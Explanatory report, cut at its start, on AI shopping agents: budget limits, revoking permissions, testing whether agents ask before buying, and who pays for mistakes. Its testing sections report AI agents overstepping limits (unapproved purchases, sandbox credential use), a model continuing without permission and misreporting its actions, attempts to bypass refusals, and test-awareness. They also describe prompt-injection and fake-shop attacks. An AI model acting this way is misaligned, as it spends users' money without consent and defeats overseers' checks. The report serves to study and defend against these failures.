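| Refund if the user cancels a month before | None | $2,780 |

An agent that looks only at the total will choose Trip 1, which is $190 cheaper. If the user then cancels for a reason the insurance doesn't cover, they could lose $2,590. A spending limit caps what the agent can pay but doesn't ensure that the user can get the money back.

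The user needs a second limit, such as "no more than $300 of this can be non-refundable", and a rule against extras they haven't asked for. AP2's standard limits don't include one on non-refundable spending, but it lets developers define new types. The shop would also have to state its refund terms in a form software can read.

Under the Legal Context Protocol, the agent retrieves the seller's terms before it commits to a purchase. The protocol ties a fingerprint of those terms to the payment, so either side can later prove which terms applied. PYMNTS reported that the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off, but the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes it as an audit trail that doesn't block any deal. The association runs the standard with a company called Integra Ledger.

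Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy*, a separate set of rules on the buyer's side, suggests limits on price, contract length and recurring charges, and conditions under which the agent should stop and ask a person. This part of the standard is only advice, so a holiday app could record every term of Trip 1 perfectly and still book it without asking.

### A grocery budget

A user who has the same groceries delivered every Saturday might allow up to $150 an order and $300 a month. If each order costs $70, the five orders in January 2027 would total $350, which is over the monthly limit.

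| Date | Order | Within $150? | Total for January | Within $300? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | $70 | Yes | $70 | Yes | Placed |
| 9 January | $70 | Yes | $140 | Yes | Placed |
| 16 January | $70 | Yes | $210 | Yes | Placed |
| 23 January | $70 | Yes | $280 | Yes | Placed |
| 30 January | $70 | Yes | $350 | No | Refused |

The new amount plus everything already spent must not exceed the budget. The fifth order would bring the total to $280 + $70 = $350, so the credential provider refuses it.

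With only the per-order limit, the fifth order would have gone through, because $70 is less than $150. An agent caught in a loop could place a $150 order every day in January and spend $4,650 without exceeding the limit.

After the refusal, the assistant should explain that the month has five Saturdays and ask whether to place this order anyway. It shouldn't try another card or cut the basket to $20 to fit the remaining budget.

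A monthly limit is hard to build with AP2 because its budget covers the whole life of a mandate and doesn't reset each month. The user would need a new $300 mandate every month. A single mandate for the year with a $3,600 budget would let the agent spend all of it in a single month, on 24 orders of $150. Even with monthly mandates, the agent could spend $300 on 31 January and another $300 the next day.

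AP2's documentation defines the per-payment limit in cents, but its sample budget of 1000.00 appears to be in dollars. A developer who entered a $300 budget in cents, as 30000, could create a $30,000 budget. The trusted surface should show the user the limit that the payment software will apply.

To enforce a monthly budget, software must also keep a running total of earlier purchases. FARIGATE's *What your agent platform must present for the gate to verify* lists shops, amounts and dates among the limits its software checks, but not running totals. A company can therefore support AP2 mandates without yet enforcing a monthly budget, so users should check whether theirs enforces one.

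Dakota, which makes payment software for agents, warns that if each shop has its own budget, every added shop raises the total the agent can spend. A $300 budget at each of three supermarkets allows $900. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a payee. It also counts payments that the agent has scheduled but not yet made, assigning each to the month when it falls due. Otherwise an agent could schedule five January orders on New Year's Day, and all would be allowed because the total was still zero.

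### Ending or pausing a permission

A standing permission should last only as long as the agent needs to finish the task, as AP2 recommends. For concert tickets, that might be the day they go on sale. For groceries, a month is reasonable, because renewing the permission gives the user a regular chance to review their purchases.

The user also needs to be able to revoke this permission immediately. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* recommends letting users manage active mandates, but it gives no procedure for cancelling one. A signed mandate could therefore stay usable until it expires, even after the user tells the assistant to stop.

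A "Stop all purchases" button should stop the software that holds the agent's key from signing anything more. In case an attacker controls the agent, the button should also tell the credential provider to reject new payments and cancel any unused tokens. The user shouldn't have to rely on a language model understanding "stop" in the chat. If a shop has already accepted an order, the assistant has to cancel that order with the shop.

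US law gives users another reason to make sure their bank knows when they revoke an agent's access. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), users who give an agent their credentials are responsible for what the agent does in a dispute with their bank, unless the bank had notice that they had revoked access or the bank broke its own security procedures.

AP2 recommends notifying users even when the agent acts alone. A useful notice gives the shop, the total, the remaining budget and the deadline for changes, for example "$70 at your usual supermarket, $90 left for January. You can change the order until 6 p.m. on Friday." The notice needs to arrive while the user can still change the order.

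With a cooling-off window, the assistant tells the user what it will buy and gives them time to object. It could send the basket on Thursday evening and order on Friday morning unless the user objects. The assistant can go ahead without a reply because the user has already approved the purchase, and the pause gives them a chance to change their mind. If they had only asked for options, silence wouldn't count as approval. A cooling-off window doesn't work for concert tickets, which may sell out in minutes. Some consumers also have a legal right to withdraw after buying, but Linklaters' *Digital commerce redefined* lists as an open question how cooling-off periods apply to purchases made by agents.

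Finally, the assistant should go back to asking when a purchase is new or unusual. *Buyer Policy* suggests asking a person about a first purchase from any seller, any commitment above a set amount and anything the agent flags as abnormal. For groceries, the assistant might also ask when the usual basket costs 20% more than last week or the order includes something the user has never bought.

Ordinary software should apply as many of these rules as possible. The Legal Context Protocol checks fields such as the amount and jurisdiction instead of reading the seller's prose, so an instruction hidden in the terms can't stop it from asking the user. A language model can still help by asking about anything unusual that the rules don't cover.

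### When a standing permission is worth giving

Letting the assistant make routine purchases without asking saves little time. If each confirmation takes 20 seconds, a user who orders groceries weekly spends about 17 minutes a year confirming orders. At $20 an hour, that time is worth 11 cents an order. If 2% of orders contain a mistake that costs $10, checking saves 20 cents an order for a user who catches every mistake and 10 cents for one who catches half. Asking before each grocery order therefore costs the user about as much as not asking.

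The better reason to stop asking about groceries is that people read approval requests less carefully as they receive more of them. Not asking about the weekly milk saves the user's attention for requests that matter more, such as one to approve a $2,590 holiday.

The case for letting an assistant buy while the user is away is stronger for time-limited offers. If tickets go on sale while the user is on a plane, an assistant that has to ask first may miss them. Anthropic's rule that Claude checks before it buys protects the user from unwanted tickets, but it has no exception for this situation.

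The first argument against standing permissions is that the user's circumstances can change. They may have gone on holiday, lost their job or already bought the item elsewhere. A permission that was right when the user granted it may now be wrong, and checking the price or shop will not reveal this. A short expiry helps, as does linking the permission to the user's calendar if they are happy to share it.

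Purchases can also change slowly without anyone noticing. The $150 order limit would let the grocery basket double from $70 to $140, while the $300 monthly limit would stop four orders averaging more than $75. Limits close to normal spending therefore catch rising prices early, but they won't catch a gradual switch to worse products at the same price. If the assistant learns the user's tastes from orders it chose itself, it may treat each substitution as a new preference.

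A standing permission could also let other people in the household buy things. A child can't currently approve a purchase in ChatGPT Wallet without passing the parent's security check. Under a standing permission, the parent passes the check once and the agent signs every later order, so a child who tells the kitchen tablet to add four tubs of ice cream to the shopping list may get them on Saturday. The assistant should let only the account holder change the list, and should confirm who is asking before it adds anything from a shared device.

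| Purchase | Stronger case | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The same groceries every week | Standing permission | Mistakes are cheap, and the user can change the order before delivery |
| Concert tickets | Standing permission for one purchase | Waiting for an answer may lose the tickets |
| Shoes that drop below $100 | Standing permission for a few weeks | The shop accepts returns, but the user may lose interest |
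| Non-refundable travel | Asking | The loss is large, and the terms matter as much as the price |
| A new subscription | Asking | One mistake leads to a charge every month |
| Medicine or a gift | Asking | A substitute within the price limit may be useless or harmful |

Whether the assistant should make the Lisbon booking while the user is away depends on how specific the user's instruction is. "Book any good hotel under $400" leaves too much to the assistant, which could book a noisy, non-refundable room. "Book Offer B if it drops below $350 by Friday, with the same dates and free cancellation" is a reasonable standing permission, because the user has already chosen the room and only the price has to change.

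## Testing whether the assistant asks when it should

Users who haven't given a standing permission rely on the assistant to ask before each purchase. One well-written request for approval doesn't show that it always asks. To find out, testers need to have the assistant shop many times in mock shops, where nobody pays real money, and count how often it buys without asking.

### Four failures to count

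The table uses an invented test of 400 tasks. Half end in a purchase that needs approval, and the other half involve only harmless steps, such as searching. A simulated user approves every request that looks right.

| Failure | Example | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without approval | The user asked for a list of rooms, and the assistant books one | 12 of 200 purchases | 6% |
| Asking needlessly | The assistant asks before a hotel search | 30 of 218 requests | 14% |
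| Asking with wrong facts | The request says March, but the checkout says April | 4 of 188 purchase requests | 2% |
| Acting differently from the approval | The user approves $372 and pays $390 | 2 of 184 correct requests | 1% |

Developers have often reported confirmation recall, which is how often the assistant asked when it needed approval. Here it is 94% (188 of 200), but 9% of purchases went wrong. The assistant made 12 without asking, the user approved four based on wrong facts, and two differed from what the user had approved.

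An assistant could reach 100% recall by asking before every click, or avoid unapproved purchases by never buying anything. Testers therefore also need to count needless requests and finished tasks.

Testers need a written rule for which questions count as needless. *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, an unofficial copy of the instructions for OpenAI's 2025 browser agent, tells the agent to confirm the final step of a purchase but not to ask before adding items to a cart. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's November 2026 guidance suggests developers tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check before irreversible actions. A hotel room with free cancellation is hard to classify, since the user can reverse the booking but owes money if they forget to cancel. Testers should decide how to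 treat such cases before they see any results.

### Test cases in pairs

Test cases work best in pairs that differ in one detail. An assistant that never asks will fail the cases in the middle column, and one that always asks will fail those in the right column.

| Case | The assistant shouldn't buy yet | The assistant can go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | The user asked for a list of rooms | The user saw the price and terms and replied "Book Offer B" |
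| Price change | The total rises from $372 to $390 after approval | The total is still $372 |
| Several apps | The user approved the hotel, but not the airport transfer from another app | The user approved one screen that listed both |
| Ambiguous reply | "Sounds good" follows a list of three offers | "Sounds good" follows "Shall I book Offer B for $372?" |
| Mislabeled tool | A tool with a read-only label places an order | A tool with the same label only searches |
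| Misleading text | A hotel description includes an instruction to book a suite | The description has no such instruction, and the user has approved the room |

Testers should grade each company's assistant against that company's own rule. Anthropic promises that Claude will check before it books anything, so Claude would be correct to ask again after the user says "Book Offer B".

Tests should include several kinds of ambiguous reply. For example, "Sounds good, but is breakfast included?" isn't approval yet, and "OK" is unclear if the assistant has just asked two questions. Testers can show the conversation to several people and ask what the user agreed to. If they disagree, the assistant should ask the user to clarify.

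The mislabeled tool mostly tests the software around the model, because the model may have no way of knowing that the label is false. For tasks with several apps, testers should also cut the connection just after a service accepts an order, to see whether the assistant places the order again.

Testing in mock shops is safe but less realistic. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) says that outside testers built mock websites and emails because OpenAI had told them to avoid real harm. It cautions that their findings may not capture the worst real-world risks.

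### How often OpenAI's agents have asked

Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI gave the model 100 requests like those it expected from users. The model made 13 errors, eight of which a user could reverse within minutes. The other five included the wrong item in a food order and a medication reminder with the wrong date. With safeguards, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have, across 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action.

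OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If Operator asked 92% of the time, users would have had to catch about 98% of the mistakes it showed them for that reduction. That seems optimistic, because people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues approved 24% of unsafe actions even with the best confirmation request.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that Operator's successor scored 91.0% and that the test understated the true rate. The score for financial transactions was 100.0%, but the card doesn't give the number of trials, so it's unclear how reliable that score is.

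By September 2026, OpenAI was also counting bad outcomes in tasks designed to cause them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, where vague instructions and similar-looking items make mistakes likely. Every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran each model with and without a written policy on when to get the user's approval, for example before purchases.

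| Model | Unauthorized transactions without the policy | Unauthorized transactions with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Users get the policy by default. It cut unauthorized transactions by more than 80% for each of the older models but by only about a third for Astra, which was already much more careful without it. Astra's rate with the policy was still 4.3%, so even a careful model sometimes breaks a written rule. OpenAI made the tasks unusually hard, so this figure shouldn't be read as the rate for real purchases.

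A newer version can also be worse. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests it had sometimes continued without asking the user's permission and had failed to report accurately what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Testers should therefore grade an assistant by the mock shop's order records, not by what the assistant says it did.

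The same model had improved on "laziness", or giving up when a task gets hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. A shopping assistant faces the same trade-off when a checkout fails, because trying again may complete the purchase or may buy something the user didn't approve.

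OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to the OpenAI summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Instructions hidden in pages and results

An agent that browses the web could meet a prompt injection in any page, ad or embedded document, as Anthropic points out.

Early browser agents were easy to mislead. Jeffrey's *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate* describes a 2025 Anthropic test in which a fake email from an employer led Claude for Chrome to delete a user's messages without asking. Results have improved since then. Some of the figures below come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, and the Opus 5 results come from the technology site The Decoder.

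| Agent or model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions | 23% |
| Claude for Chrome | Anthropic's tests, with new safeguards | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 15 attempts per scenario | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

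The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the agents. Even the Gray Swan figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may come from different sets of attacks.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker can keep trying. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, according to VentureBeat. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attempt succeeded against the same model, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

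OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never eliminate prompt injection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. Confirmation helps when the user can see that something is wrong. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for an out-of-office reply, and a hidden instruction in an email makes the agent send the user's resignation instead. The user would refuse if the agent first asked, "Send this resignation letter?"

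But suppose hidden text in a hotel listing makes the assistant treat Offer C as the best match. The assistant then asks the user to approve the right hotel and dates for $395 with no refund. Every fact is correct and the price is under $400, so the user has little reason to refuse and unknowingly approves the attacker's choice.

A test that counts only unapproved purchases would record this case as a success. Testers should run the same request with and without the misleading text and count how often the recommended offer changes.

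### Manipulative and fake shops

A shop can mislead an agent without hiding any instructions. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested web agents on 700 tasks that contained dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they didn't intend. The designs worked on agents in more than 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people. Larger models and longer reasoning made agents more susceptible, and neither warnings in the instructions nor separate guardrail models helped consistently.

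Those agents date from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a more capable model is safer in a manipulative shop. A good confirmation would show the user an extra the shop had slipped into the cart, but not a cheaper option the shop had hidden from the agent.

A fake shop is more dangerous because the user may get nothing. For *Scamlexity* (2025), the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart site and told Comet, a browser with a built-in AI agent, to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs, the agent stopped or asked the user to finish the checkout. In others, it filled in the saved address and card details and bought the watch without asking. Guardio sells protection against scams, so it had a reason to publicize the failures, and a few runs can't show how often they happen.

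Asking first might not have helped if the confirmation had copied the name "Walmart" from the page. The assistant's software should instead show the site's web address and, where possible, a merchant name that a payment company has verified.

### Rules the model can't skip

Software outside the model can hold each payment until it finds a matching record of the user's approval, and hidden text can't make it skip that check. The software is also easier to test than the model. If it blocks a $390 charge once when the user approved $372, testers don't need to repeat that case thousands of times.

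A model's learned restraint can change from one version to the next, so each version needs its own test. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A sandbox without those weaknesses would have kept both models away from the files.

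The outside rule still depends on the software recognizing purchases and covering every way of paying. The software may miss a purchase if a tool has a false label. If it holds the "place order" tool but lets the agent open the hotel's website with the user's saved card, the agent can buy the room there.

Models do look for such alternatives. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around warnings or access restrictions in 64% of cases, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra. Most of these tests were low-stakes. In another test, after a checking system called Auto-review refused a request, Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating similar commands, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps left by the system's poor configuration. Astra made no such attempts.

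The record of approval has to come from the user too. If the model classifies "sounds good" as a yes and writes the record itself, the software is only checking the model's classification. A button or fingerprint check avoids this problem.

Some checks outside the model are also models, and they make mistakes. Auto-review is one example, and another is Operator's monitor, which paused the agent when it detected a possible prompt injection. In OpenAI's test, the monitor caught 76 of 77 attacks but also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, about one in 298. If a purchase took 30 screens and the false alarms were independent, about one purchase in ten would be paused needlessly.

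### What a clean test result proves

Suppose an assistant asks correctly in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%:

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. At that rate, a million purchases would include 10,000 without approval, which at $200 each would cost users $2 million. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

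A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean trials.

| Independent trials with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Unapproved purchases per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A company that wants to support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,400 in total. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 5's perfect result in 129 browser scenarios is consistent with an attack success rate as high as about 2.3%, even if those scenarios fairly represent real attacks.

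Real tests are rarely this simple, partly because their trials aren't independent. If each attack on Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. It took about 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. Repeating 100 scenarios 300 times gives 30,000 runs, but if each scenario always gave the same result, those runs would provide only as much evidence as 100 trials. The failure rate could then plausibly be as high as about 3%, instead of 0.01%.

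The mix of cases also matters. If testers divide 300 trials equally among the six cases in the earlier table, each case gets 50 trials, and an assistant that passes all 50 could still have a failure rate of nearly 6% in that case. If the assistant fails in 5% of price changes and nowhere else, and prices change in 2% of purchases, it will make 1,000 bad purchases in every million.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Claude Fable 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than earlier Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model asks more reliably when it suspects a test, the results will overstate how reliably it asks in real use, and running more trials won't correct that. Making the mock shops more realistic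 may help.

Companies can collect further evidence from real purchases by having software compare every order with the user's recorded approval and flag any order that has no approval or doesn't match it. A service that handles 25,000 purchases a day would check 30,000 in just over a day. This comparison can't detect a purchase that an attacker chose and the user approved, so the company should also ask a sample of users whether they got what they wanted.

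## Correcting a wrong purchase and deciding who pays

Some of an assistant's purchases will go wrong, however well it does in tests. Suppose a user's receipt shows their two nights in Lisbon in April instead of March. The user may have typed the wrong month, the assistant may have misread it, or Service B may have changed the dates at checkout. Who should pay depends on which of these happened, and the user needs a record to find out.

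### What to record

| Item | Lisbon example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The user's messages, including "12 to 14 March" | Did the user ask for March? |
| The options, in the order shown | Offers B, A and C, with the totals and terms each service returned | Did the assistant pass over a better offer? |
| The confirmation as displayed | Every line on the screen and the words on the button | What did the user agree to? |
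| The user's reply | "Book for $372", pressed at 6:12 p.m. after a fingerprint check | Did the user agree to this screen? |
| The order and the charge | Service B's checkout, its receipt and the card payment | Did the merchant charge the approved amount? |
| The assistant's own choices | Double bed, no breakfast | Who made the choice that went wrong? |

Software should save each item as it happens, instead of leaving a language model to reconstruct it afterward.

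The last row is the hardest to fill in because, as PYMNTS points out, there is often no record separating what the shopper allowed from what the agent decided alone. Software can create this record by tagging each checkout field with its source, such as a user's message, a saved preference, the app's default or the model's guess. If the month is tagged "guess", the April booking came from the model's guess. AP2's signed mandates can prove what was in the final cart, but they don't include the offers the user turned down.

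### Who should hold the record

This record shows where the user will be sleeping in March and how much they were prepared to spend. It would reveal more if the assistant saved every page it opened "in case of a dispute", so the assistant should save only what relates to a purchase. A lawsuit filed on 27 November 2026 concerns the same kind of history. It alleges that Perplexity's Comet browser sent the company the full address of each page users visited, even after they had turned off access to their browsing history, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*. The court hasn't ruled on the claim.

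The company also needs to limit how long it keeps the record. US cardholders generally have 60 days from the first statement showing a billing error to report it, while customers in the European Union and the UK have up to 13 months to report an unauthorized payment. Keeping the full record for 14 months would cover both periods. After that, the company could delete everything except the receipt.

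The assistant's company already has most of this information, but it may have caused the mistake, so it shouldn't hold the only copy. The user should be able to download the whole record. The card issuer needs only the confirmation, the reply and the charge. The merchant needs even less, and shouldn't see the original request, because a hotel that knows a guest would have paid $400 has a reason to charge $400 next time.

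To stop anyone from rewriting the record later without being detected, the assistant's software can send a hash of it to the payment company at the time of purchase. The company can't read the record from the hash, but anyone with a copy of the record can check it against the hash to see whether it has changed.

### The merchant of record

The merchant of record is the business that sells the item and takes the customer's payment. OpenAI tells merchants in the Agentic Commerce Protocol that they, not OpenAI, have this role. The merchant's name appears on the card statement, and the merchant handles refunds and chargebacks. In a chargeback, the card issuer takes back a payment from the merchant after the customer disputes it.

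This arrangement gives the user a familiar place to complain, but the merchant can pay for someone else's mistake. If the assistant booked the wrong month and the user won a chargeback, Service B would lose $372 even though it processed a valid order correctly.

Visa intends to apply essentially the same rules to disputes over AI agents' purchases as to any other dispute (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*). Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, said those rules are based on whether the consumer really intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He acknowledged a new possibility, in which both did their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem." Visa is changing its tokens and the data it collects to prevent such problems. Better data should also make it possible to identify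 more of the cases where the assistant was at fault, but Forestell didn't say who would then pay.

The table applies this to three mistakes.

| Mistake | Ask the merchant for | Ask the card issuer for | Ask the assistant's company for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant bought something the user never approved | Cancellation | Reversal of an unauthorized charge | The record and any money still lost |
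| The user approved a misleading summary | Cancellation as a courtesy, unless the merchant supplied the error | Help only if the merchant misdescribed the offer | The money lost |
| The merchant delivered something else | A refund or replacement | A chargeback | The record, as evidence |

### A booking the user never approved

Suppose the user asked for a list of rooms, and the assistant booked Offer A for $360 with no refund. The user should tell the merchant immediately that they didn't authorize the booking, because a hotel that finds out in December has three months to resell the room.

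If the hotel refuses, the user may have to argue that they never agreed to a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing. The federal E-SIGN Act also accepts contracts made through electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound."

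Neither law settles whether a purchase that goes against the user's instructions is attributable to the user. The uniform act's 1999 commentary says that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. But it assumes that the tool is a preset program, and adds that courts might need to read the definition of "electronic agent" differently if agents become able to act autonomously.

Under the uniform act, people can also get out of a contract if they made a mistake while dealing with a seller's automated system and the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They have to notify the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it. A seller can't remove this right in its terms.

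The rule fits an assistant's mistake poorly. It covers an error "made by the individual", and a court might not count the assistant's error as the user's own. Most checkouts also have a review page, and a seller could argue that this gave enough of a chance to correct the error, even if only the assistant saw it.

Some retailers now address agents in their terms. Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026, version of 22 March) accepts only agents that both the customer and Target have approved. It treats an agent's actions "within the scope of your approved permissions" as the customer's own. But a later sentence does the same for purchases by an agent "that you have authorized", which a retailer could read as covering everything an approved agent buys. The customer must review the agent's activity and promptly report anything unauthorized. Target says it will judge disputes by the permissions in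 effect at the time, the evidence of authorization and the applicable law.

These terms don't bind the card issuer. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a US credit cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, so a user charged $360 for a room would owe at least $310 less if the charge was unauthorized. Use is unauthorized under the Act if someone other than the cardholder uses the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. "Apparent authority" means that the cardholder's own conduct gave the seller good reason to believe the buyer had permission. A user who connected the assistant to Service B and saved a card there may have given the seller that reason.

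Debit cards carry more risk. A customer whose card is stolen is liable for at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. After that, their liability can reach $500, or more if they ignore their statements for too long. If the customer gave someone the means to pay, the bank can treat that person's payments as authorized until the customer withdraws permission. The customer is better off with a capped token that requires their approval for each purchase, because a charge without an approval is easier to identify.

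The user's claim against the assistant's company is easiest to state when the company has promised to ask first, as Anthropic has. It may be harder to enforce, because consumer software terms often limit what a company has to pay. Companies should still refund purchases that their own records show the user didn't approve, because they control the software that can hold an order until the user approves it, and neither the hotel nor the user can fix it.

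Such a promise would cost a company little if its assistant were reliable. If one purchase in 10,000 lacked approval and the average purchase cost $200, full refunds would average two cents per purchase. At a 1% failure rate, they would average $2. A company that finds the promise too expensive has a good reason to delay the feature. Some users would make false claims, but the company could catch most of them using the record of the confirmation and the fingerprint check.

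### A misleading summary

Suppose the confirmation for Offer B showed the booking as fully refundable until 10 March, but Service B's checkout listed it as non-refundable. The user pressed "Book for $372", and their plans later fell through.

The card issuer will probably see a valid payment for the right amount. The sale also looks valid under Visa's two questions, since the user meant to buy the room and the merchant processed the order correctly. The mistake happened between the user's decision to buy and the merchant's handling of the order.

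The record should show where the false line came from. If Service B's app sent the wrong terms, the user has a good argument that Service B should honor those terms. If the language model generated a false refund deadline, the assistant's company should pay the $372, because the user relied on what the assistant displayed and the merchant had no way to see it.

Some summaries mislead without saying anything false. Mastercard gives the example of an agent that takes "pants" in its British sense and buys underwear. If the confirmation said only "blue pants, size M", both the shopper and the shop could truthfully say they had followed it. An assistant can avoid this by showing the product's category and picture. If the item is already on its way, returning it under the shop's policy may be the quickest remedy.

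### The wrong room

The user approved a double room at Hotel Azul, but the hotel has given them a single. This is an ordinary consumer dispute, and the assistant's involvement makes little difference to who is responsible. The user should ask the hotel to move them to a double or refund the difference.

In the US, credit card rules treat goods or services "not delivered as agreed" as a billing error. The user has to notify the issuer in writing within 60 days. The issuer then has two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute, and the user can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. In the UK, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act can make a credit card company liable along with the seller when an item costs more than £100 and up to £30,000. But the protection may not apply if the user paid a booking site and the hotel broke the contract.

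The US billing-error rule doesn't cover complaints about the quality of something the customer has accepted. A user who finds that a "quiet" room is above a nightclub should therefore complain on the first night, not at checkout. The rule also refers to acceptance by the consumer's "designee", and it is unsettled whether an AI assistant could be one. If it could, an assistant that clicked "order received" might weaken the user's claim, so it shouldn't click that before the user has seen the item.

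Here the assistant's company has to provide evidence. A hotel can edit its listing after a complaint, so the copy the assistant saved when booking may be the only proof that the hotel promised a double room.

### European rules on ordering, withdrawal and payment

European Union law gives shoppers three protections that partly overlap with a good confirmation.

The Consumer Rights Directive requires an online seller to show the main features and total price just before the order, and to label the button "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the seller doesn't, the consumer isn't bound. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a hotel's claim for cancellation fees against a customer who had clicked a Booking.com button that read "complete booking" in German. The court ruled that only the words on the button determine whether the label is clear enough. UK regulations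 contain a similar button rule.

These laws were written for purchases where a person sees the button. The directive requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that they will have to pay, and it is unsettled whether they do so when an assistant clicks for them. A user who pressed "Book for $372" in the chat has in substance acknowledged the cost, but to the assistant's company instead of the seller. When the assistant buys under a standing permission, the user hasn't seen any button for that purchase.

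The directive and the UK regulations also let consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period starts on delivery. This is a good remedy for an assistant's mistake because the shopper doesn't need to prove whose fault it was. A shopper can return the wrong running shoes, though they may have to pay the postage. But the right doesn't cover accommodation or leisure events on specific dates, so the assistant should take the most care to confirm purchases like the Lisbon room or concert tickets.

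Payment law provides the third protection. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, banks must normally check two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, before an online payment. For online card payments, the approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. If Service B raised the price from $372 to $390, the approval would no longer be valid. The rules have exceptions, including one for some payments of up to €30, so many small grocery orders would go through without the two-factor check.

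If a payment is unauthorized, the provider normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. Customers can lose up to €50 in some cases, or £35 in the UK, and more if they were grossly negligent. The provider can't prove authorization merely by showing that someone used the card. But a user who gives an assistant their banking password may have broken their duty to keep it safe, and it is unclear whether that amounts to gross negligence.

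Under both sets of payment rules, a customer who has authorized a seller to take payments without knowing the exact amount also has eight weeks to claim back a payment that was higher than they could reasonably have expected. Someone who lets a shop charge for a weekly basket could claim if the usual $70 became $150, although a signed limit of $150 would weaken the argument that the amount was unexpected.

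### Consent to charges in children's games

The closest US precedent on consent involves purchases in children's games. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Apple asked parents for a password without telling them that entering it would also let their child keep buying for 15 minutes. One girl spent $2,600 in the game *Tap Pet Hotel*. Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million, and Google settled a similar case for at least $19 million.

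In 2016, a federal judge in Seattle ruled that Amazon had unfairly billed parents for children's purchases without the parents' informed consent. Amazon had offered refunds, but the judge counted the time parents spent seeking them as part of the harm. Amazon later agreed to a refund program covering more than $70 million in charges.

An assistant that treated one fingerprint check as permission for every purchase in the next 15 minutes would repeat Apple's design. The user would have agreed to one charge and couldn't have known about the others. The Apple order required the company to get express, informed consent and to let customers withdraw consent to future charges. A company that offers standing permissions should therefore explain them before the user agrees and provide a button that ends them.

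The precedent has limits. Apple and Google settled, so no court ruled on the claims against them, and a child's tap on "buy" is different from a model's mistake. But the Amazon ruling suggests that offering refunds isn't enough to defend an approval process that fails to get consent.

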